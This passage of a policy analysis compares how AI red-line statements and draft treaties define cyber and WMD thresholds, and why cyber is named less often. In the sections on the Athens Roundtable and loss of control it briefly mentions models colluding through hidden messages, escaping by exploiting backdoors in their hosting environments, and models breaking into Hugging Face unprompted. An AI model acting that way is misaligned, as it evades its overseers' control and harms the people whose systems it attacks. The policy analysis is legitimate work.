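Whether an attack would cause "serious financial losses" depends on the victim as well as the model. Suppose a model's attack causes a shutdown that costs a town $200,000 an hour. If the staff can run the pumps by hand after two hours, the loss is $400,000. If they have to wait two weeks for replacement equipment, the same attack by the same model causes a loss of about $67 million.

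A drafter could avoid this by setting a technical test, such as whether the model can stop the pumps. But then a developer might have to halt training over an attack that a town would barely notice.

"Uncontrolled release" mostly covers the developer's conduct. An inspector would need to know whether anyone can download the model, who has an account, how the company checks their identities, and how well it protects its servers from thieves. Testers can help with one part by trying to get past the model's refusals, but they can't learn from the model whether the company gave access to a criminal with forged papers.

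Control by one developer also keeps an ability scarce only for a limited time. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking, and AISI later found a narrower gap. That comparison doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do, one company could comply fully with the Global Call's example while another gave everyone much the same ability.

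Measuring how much a model helps a "novice" requires tests with novices, and AISI's ranges measure only what the model does on its own. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" and sets the baseline as the tools that existed in 2021. The Global Call's wording defines neither. Without a fixed baseline, a dangerous model can seem to add very little help if testers compare it with last year's model, which was already dangerous.

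To judge whether an attack is "novel", testers need another kind of outside evidence, because they have to know which attacks already exist. Intelligence agencies keep some of theirs secret, so a method that looks original to a company's experts may already be known to a government.

### When repairs fall behind

The Global Call's phrase "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles" is the hardest to apply, because it compares two rates and the developer controls only one of them.

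Suppose a model finds 120 exploitable flaws a week and the people who maintain the software fix 90. The backlog grows by 30 a week, so the model meets the condition. After 20 weeks, 600 flaws remain unfixed.

Then the maintainers improve and fix 130 a week. The model hasn't changed, but the condition lapses because the phrase compares rates and ignores the backlog. Attackers have the most flaws to choose from at that moment, because the backlog has peaked at 600. It shrinks by 10 a week, so clearing it will take another 60 weeks.

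The figure of 120 depends on the budget as well as the model, because someone who runs twice as many copies of the model may find nearly twice as many flaws. Two developers could also each have a model that finds 60 flaws a week, with no overlap between them. The two models would outpace the maintainers only in combination, and it's unclear from the wording which developer would have to control the release of its model.

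The figure for repairs is also ambiguous, because it could count fixes issued or fixes installed. A hospital may not install a fix until months after the software maker issues it. If makers issue 130 fixes a week but hospitals and power companies can install only 80, the condition has lapsed by the count of fixes issued, but the backlog of uninstalled repairs is growing by 40 a week by the count of fixes installed.

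Suppose a treaty halted training whenever a model met this condition. The developer would have to stop in the first week. Stopping wouldn't reduce the 120, because the existing model could go on finding flaws, and it wouldn't raise the 90 either. The halt would end only when the maintainers sped up, so the developer would have a good reason to help them, perhaps by lending them the model to write repairs.

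But training could resume in week 21, with 600 flaws still open. If the next model finds 200 a week, the backlog grows by 70 a week and the developer has to stop again. Whether training could continue would depend on how fast people outside the company fixed flaws, and some of them might be its competitors. Google and Microsoft both maintain widely used software and develop AI models, so either could prolong a rival's halt by repairing its own products slowly. The harm to their own customers would probably deter them, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

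The patching test suits a release delay better than a training halt, because a delay gives defenders time to catch up. Even then, the delay should last until the backlog is small, which in this example means about week 80 instead of week 21. A training halt needs a condition that stays met until the developer changes the model or its safeguards, such as the model finding 100 exploitable flaws a week on a fixed budget. The halt would then continue even if maintainers doubled their patching speed.

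## Why do texts name cyber less regularly than weapons of mass destruction?

All the wordings compared above deal with hacking, except the compute cap. Many other texts about dangerous AI don't mention hacking, and before 2026 scientists, campaigners and governments were slightly more likely to mention weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The few texts from 2026 don't show this difference. The most likely explanation for the earlier difference is that treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, so a drafter who names them is asking governments to apply a rule they have accepted.

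### The count

The count covers 18 texts in which scientists, campaigners, treaty drafters or governments set limits on AI or ask for them. It excludes journal papers, commentary, and anything that AI companies or their employees issued, alone or with governments.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Its signatories mention national security and human extinction, but no particular weapon or kind of attack. *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) is the Chinese version of a declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, urging governments to manage AI in the public interest. Its signatories warn that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but don't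 mention cyberattacks in any of their three areas for urgent action.

A text counts as naming WMD if it mentions a nuclear, biological or chemical danger from AI, and as naming cyber if it mentions AI attacking computer systems. Rules about protecting a developer's own computers don't count as naming cyber, and neither does a state's right to hack someone who breaks a treaty. The statement from the Oxford meeting clearly names WMD but not cyber, because IDAIS (2023) warned that AI might soon "help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction" and didn't mention hacking. The Shanghai row follows Concordia AI's summary.

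| Text | WMD | Cyber | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, 2023 | Yes | No | – |
| Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | No | No | – |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Yes | Yes | "Serious" losses, with no amount |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | No | – |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | No | No | Refers back to Beijing |
| World Economic Forum list, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Any unauthorised break-in |
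| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Each company sets its own |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | No | No | – |
| Global Call, signed text, 2025 | Yes | No | – |
| MIRI book's draft treaty, 2025 | No | No | – |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Global Call, website examples, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Disruption of critical infrastructure, undefined |
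| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | No | – |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, 2025 | No | No | – |
| Athens Roundtable, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None |
| The Elders, 2026 | Yes | No | – |
| IDAIS, London, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Left for governments and developers to set |
| Scientists' open letter, October 2026 | No | Yes | "Cyber-capable", undefined |

Eleven texts name weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and eight name cyber. Seven texts name both, four name only WMD, one names only cyber, and six name neither.

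Even this gap depends on a generous reading of two texts. The signed text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines mentions "engineered pandemics" without saying that AI would help anyone make a weapon, and the Elders' signatories mention only "risks". Without those two, nine texts name WMD and eight name cyber. But a collection of texts about cyber conditions is likely to favour texts that mention cyber, so a wider sample would probably show a bigger gap. Specialists have written whole statements about AI and WMD. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* covers only AI and the life sciences, and its signatories include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also signed the Global Call. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) drew on discussions among more than 100 experts in April 2026. None of the 18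 texts was devoted to cyber until October 2026.

The gap between cyber and WMD comes from texts published before 2026. Until then, every text that named cyber also named WMD, while three named WMD alone. WMD was the standard example, and cyber was an optional addition. In 2026, two texts name cyber and two name WMD. Three texts are too few to establish a trend, but other evidence from that year points the same way. The London scientists put cyberattacks first, the Paris declaration (left out of the count because companies signed it too) mentions cyber misuse, and the Global Call's organisers report that cyber came up at every workshop they held. Even The Elders' 2026 declaration on AI and nuclear weapons mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks on civilian and strategic infrastructure.

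Naming a danger is also much easier than defining how much of it is too much. Drafters name cyber less often than WMD, but they define it no less precisely. Of the eight texts that name cyber, only the World Economic Forum list and SB 53 come close to a threshold that someone could apply without further definitions. The WMD thresholds are no better. In the Beijing statement, IDAIS forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design such weapons, without saying how much is substantial. The Global Call's example uses "facilitate", which could cover ordinary chemistry tutoring. SB 53 applies the same casualty and damage figures to both dangers, and the World Economic Forum found its WMD line harder to define than its line on break-ins.

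### What happened at the Athens Roundtable

Some of the differences between these texts surely come from who wrote them. The Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, is a useful comparison because the same organisers asked the same questions about cyber and weapons of mass destruction on the same day. Its closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, AI companies and national AI safety institutes.

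In its section on WMD, The Future Society lists one main risk, which is that AI gives malicious people expertise that used to require years of training and access to an advanced laboratory. The section's one red line addresses this risk directly and would forbid AI systems from giving answers that could help such people develop the weapons. A developer might comply by blocking certain formulas, molecular structures and protein sequences.

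In the part on cyber, the risks and the red lines don't match up:

| Unacceptable risk | Red line |
|---|---|
| AI that plans attacks, or finds and exploits zero-days, faster than defenders can cope | None |
| AI systems that collude with each other or with outsiders through hidden messages | Ban the deployment of models able to do this |
| A compromised or misaligned model that gets at sensitive data | Keep such data, and infrastructure, away from models that haven't passed a security audit |

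No red line covers the risk that most people would think of first, which is a criminal using a model to attack an organisation from outside. The ban on hidden messages between AI systems addresses control more than hacking, and participants proposed much the same ban under loss of control and critical infrastructure. The rule on data protects an organisation only from a model it has let in.

The Future Society doesn't explain the missing red line. Its report lists political or technical hurdles, recommendations, or both for most subjects, but neither for cyber or human rights. Someone may have proposed a ban on automated attacks that was left out because the organisers included only ideas with notable support. The organisers also worked from anonymised transcripts with the help of analysis software, so a suggestion could have been lost in that process. Still, the session shows that a group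 can call automated hacking unacceptable and then not write a rule against it.

The annex lists "autonomous zero-day discovery" among the unacceptable risks, without requiring that the system exploit what it discovers. As a red line, that would outlaw a tool that finds flaws and privately reports them to the software's maker. Nothing in the cyber discussion itself goes that far, which someone who reads only the annex could miss.

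### Treaties that already ban the weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban those weapons outright. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is weaker, since it limits the spread of nuclear weapons but recognises five states that have them. A drafter who writes that AI must not help anyone make nerve gas is applying an existing ban to a new tool, and few governments would object publicly.

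Several Athens participants wanted to build on this directly. They argued that new treaties might turn out weaker than the old ones, and that lawyers should instead bring cases asking courts to apply the old ones to AI. The Future Society doesn't set out the legal steps, but for chemical weapons they might look like this:

1. Under the convention, a state must never help "anyone" to develop chemical weapons, and it must forbid people and companies on its territory to do so.
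2. Campaigners sue over a model that gives its users working instructions for a nerve agent.
3. The court rules that selling access to the model counts as forbidden help.
4. The government has to stop the sales, although the convention doesn't mention AI.

The third step is the doubtful one, because the company would say it never meant to help anybody make a weapon. The route would also do little to halt training, since an unfinished model that nobody outside the company can use hasn't helped anyone yet.

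Existing treaties may help explain why drafters favour WMD, since some WMD lines cite them. The Beijing weapons line and the Global Call's WMD example both mention the biological and chemical conventions, while the cyber lines beside them mention no law. As proof that rivals can agree on red lines, the Global Call's organisers also cite historical precedents, which include WMD treaties but nothing about hacking. They note that states negotiated two of these treaties during the Cold War, and that inspectors under the chemical convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

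The Seoul ministers' statement may best fit the explanation that texts name the weapons treaties ban. Its example of dangerous help covers chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds that treaties ban outright, and omits both nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. But drafters don't need a treaty to name a weapon. The Oxford statement names WMD without citing a treaty, and the London statement cites none in its long section on biology.

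A treaty can also create an organisation to implement it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in a March 2026 report it began to list the ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The Global Call's organisers suggest that such work could become the basis for new red lines. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, signed the Call. Cyberweapons have no international inspectorate, and so no staff whose job includes working out how AI affects a ban on them.

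Some international rules do cover hacking. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, a state should not violate international law by intentionally damaging infrastructure that serves the public or by knowingly supporting such an attack. Under others, states should protect their own infrastructure, not knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools.

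These norms cover what states do, not what AI can do. If a company trains a model that can shut down a power grid, nobody has broken the norm on infrastructure, because no state has attacked anything. If a government then uses the model to black out a neighbouring country in peacetime, it almost certainly breaks the norm, but the model's existence is still not a violation. If a criminal gang does it, the issue is whether the gang's government knew and let it happen. The norm on malicious tools comes closest to a limit on AI, but a general-purpose model that can hack because it is good at programming isn't obviously a malicious tool.

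Because the norms are voluntary, a court couldn't extend them to AI the way the Athens participants hoped to extend the weapons conventions.

Cyber rules can build on binding treaties against cybercrime, including the Budapest Convention of 2001 and a UN convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Countries that join must punish people who break into computers, or who make or sell tools for doing so with criminal intent. This covers a thief who uses an AI model, but no treaty bans a cyber capability, such as a class of cyberweapon, regardless of who has it or why they want it.

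The people who might write a cyber condition also work rather separately. GCSCC, a cybersecurity research centre at the University of Oxford, reported after a conference that international negotiations on AI and on cybersecurity were taking place independently and risked being misaligned.

This explanation has the most support in what participants said. But they cited the treaties as a reason for hope about WMD red lines, and nobody at Athens is on record as saying that cyber should wait for its own treaty.

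### Hacking skill also helps defenders

Drafters name biological weapons even though the knowledge that helps someone design a dangerous virus also helps others make a vaccine. So while a drafter might leave out hacking for fear of banning defence along with attack, that fear alone doesn't explain why texts name cyber less regularly.

In the statement that Tsinghua AIR published, the London scientists wanted approved defenders to have early access to cyber models. They also wanted access to the most dangerous biological capabilities limited to approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, "until broader defences mature". The need for defence affected these requests, but it didn't stop the scientists from naming either danger.

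Defenders can act on what they learn faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Once a software maker knows about a flaw, it can send a fix to every customer, whereas a virologist who learns about a dangerous pathogen can't make eight billion people immune to it. Early access to a cyber model is therefore very useful to defenders, which makes an outright ban harder to justify, though how useful it is, and how soon, is less clear. According to the US National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, experts they convened think that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term but can strengthen security in the long run if people invest in defence and coordinate.

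Drafters of cyber rules have accidentally hurt defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added a category for software used to secretly break into computers. Security researchers objected that they might need an export licence just to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The member countries exempted such reports in 2017.

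This could explain why so few of the texts restrict the discovery of flaws, and why the red line is missing at Athens. A filter can look for the recipe for a known nerve agent, and the chemical convention lists chemicals to watch. Nobody can keep a list of forbidden zero-days, because a flaw soon stops being a zero-day once it is listed.

The needs of defence explain why some texts word cyber narrowly better than they explain why others omit it entirely. If the Seoul ministers' statement had included a line about AI that helps people attack hospitals, that line would not have threatened defenders. None of the drafters cites the needs of defence as a reason for leaving cyber out.

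### Governments hack each other

Governments may not want a red line on something they do all the time. By early March 2026, China was protesting over reports that the US Department of Defense was talking to major AI companies about automatically scouting China's power facilities and other sensitive networks so it could attack them in a war. China Daily reported that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of having already attacked China's critical infrastructure and "pre-positioned" itself there, meaning hidden inside networks for later use. American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of doing the same in the United States. China also promised to take protective measures, according to OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents.

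If this were why cyber is missing, governments would leave it out of their own texts and independent scientists would name it freely. The official texts only partly fit that pattern. The Seoul ministers left cyber out, but the EU code and California's SB 53 include it. Those two apply to companies that develop AI, though, and place no limits on armies or spies. Governments seem willing to name cyberattacks in rules that apply to others.

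The scientists' statements fit a little better with the idea that drafters avoided offending states. The Beijing signatories made no exception for states, but the London signatories wrote about attackers outside government, which avoids a quarrel with the states whose help they wanted. However, they may have chosen that wording only because the danger they described, criminals with state-level tools, comes from people outside government.

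The Athens report doesn't fit this explanation well. It gives the "strategic value of offensive CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as one reason why states might resist restraint, but lists no such obstacle for cyber. So the participants raised military value as a problem for the weapons that texts name more often. They presumably knew that states value hacking too, since national security exemptions came up under loss of control.

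Texts may name cyber less regularly because states have not publicly given it up. Most governments have promised not to have chemical or biological weapons, so a country that secretly wants them can hardly object to a red line on AI that helps people make them. Governments have made no such promise about hacking and can object openly. If this is the reason, military interest matters mainly because there is no treaty, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

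No drafter says that cyber is missing because governments want to keep hacking, but this proves little because few people would give that reason in a public statement.

### Money and disruption instead of mass death

An engineered virus could kill millions of people, while even a very bad cyberattack mostly costs money. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most destructive so far, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and no known deaths. A drafter with room for one example of catastrophe might well choose the engineered virus.

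The texts often describe cyberattacks as less severe than weapons of mass destruction. The Future Society calls AI help with WMD an "existential threat to global security", but says automated hacking poses "immediate and serious societal challenges". The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious losses, while the one on weapons sets no minimum level of harm, presumably because any weapon of mass destruction is harmful enough. The London scientists hoped to keep damage from cyberattacks "below societal-scale" and feared "mass casualties" from biological threats.

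Whether a cyberattack qualifies under a law like California's SB 53 depends heavily on how the law measures harm. NotPetya did ten times the damage that SB 53 requires but would not have met its casualty threshold. If the law counted only deaths and injuries, a cyberattack would have to do something like disable many hospitals at once to qualify.

The Global Call's signed text is the best evidence against the idea that cyberattacks are left out because they aren't deadly enough. It omits them but mentions disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, none of which is itself mass death. The text had space for only a few examples, and "national and international security concerns" may have seemed to cover hacking well enough.

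Deadliness alone also does not easily explain the order in the London statement. The scientists put cyber first because they expected it to cause significant damage within a year, even though they considered biology potentially far more deadly.

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the second MIRI draft, come closest to giving the scale of harm as their reason for leaving out cyber. They built their agreement around extinction, which they don't expect cyberattacks or new biological weapons to cause, so they leave both out. Their reasoning therefore can't explain why other texts name only WMD.

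### A skill that grew by degrees

People with little skill were attacking computers long before chatbots could help them. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier recalls that L0pht, a group of expert hackers, told a US Senate committee they could take down the internet in half an hour. He contrasts them with "script kiddies", amateurs who ran programs other people had written. As such programs spread and improved, the number of possible attackers grew, and AI is now speeding up that growth.

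It is hard to say when AI help with hacking became a new danger. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* lists four main uses of AI in attacks: tricking people into giving up information, making malicious software, spreading disinformation, and scouting targets. A model that only writes convincing emails helps with the first. A 2023 ban on AI that helps hackers would therefore have covered the chatbots people were using to write job applications.

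If drafters left cyber out because AI's cyber capabilities grew gradually, they should have started naming it after a visible jump, and the dates partly fit. The London scientists met days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the October letter followed a summer of break-ins by AI models. The change was also quick by the standards of diplomacy, since a problem that negotiators dismissed in early 2025 could have become urgent before the next round of talks ended. In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported that the use of AI in cyberattacks had gone from a research curiosity to an industrial-scale capability in eighteen months.

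But the Beijing signatories named cyberattacks in March 2024, more than two years before the Paris Peace Forum's report. A World Economic Forum paper and the EU code did so in 2025, and none of the three texts came in response to a jump.

AI's skill in biology also grew gradually. According to the London statement, leading AI systems went in two years from well below PhD-level experts to above them in answering open-ended questions, planning experiments and solving problems in the laboratory. When Oliver Habryka complained about red lines that AI had already slightly crossed, he was referring to prohibited weapons, not hacking. At Athens, participants discussing AI that improves itself admitted that any threshold would be arbitrary because the process had already begun, but they still discussed an outright ban.

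WMD may be the easier danger to name because AI that helped people make them would be a clearer break from the past, though none of the drafters gives this reason. Hacking tools were sold openly for years, often for good reasons, so AI joined an existing market. Nobody has ever been able to buy a legal kit for making nerve gas, so the first software that really helps an amateur make it would be something new. Gradual growth in hacking tools better explains why the cyber thresholds are vague than why some texts don't mention cyber at all.

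### Hacking as part of losing control

Six of the 18 texts name neither cyber nor weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement refers back to the Beijing red lines, which cover both. The other five (the three draft treaties, the Shanghai statement and the Statement on Superintelligence) are mainly about AI that escapes human control. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody has little reason to list its methods, because the remedy would be not to build it, whether it might use a virus or take over the power grid.

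This is the best explanation for the six texts that name neither WMD nor cyber, and the MIRI drafters more or less give it themselves. It doesn't explain why cyber is named less regularly than WMD, because these texts omit both.

Drafters who worry about hacking may still leave it out of a text because a line on escape can seem to cover it already, since an AI system has to hack to get out of its developer's computers. Escape doesn't require making chemical weapons, so help with those remains a separate subject with its own line. At Athens, participants discussing loss of control feared that a capable model would get around restrictions by "finding and exploiting backdoors in their own hosting environments", which describes a cyberattack without calling it one. The clearest ban to come out of the discussion of cyber was the one on hidden messages, which belongs just as much under loss of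 control.

Other drafters listed cyber as its own item. The Beijing statement has separate lines for self-replication, power-seeking and cyberattacks, and the Global Call's organisers also list cyber separately from self-replication and from systems that nobody can shut down.

Treating cyber as part of loss of control leaves out ordinary crime. Suppose a treaty bans only AI that its developer can't control, and a gang uses an obedient model to shut down a hospital for ransom. The model did what its user asked, and the developer can switch it off at any time, so it doesn't breach the treaty. A cyber red line against helping human attackers would cover this case, but not necessarily the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because no attacker had asked them to.
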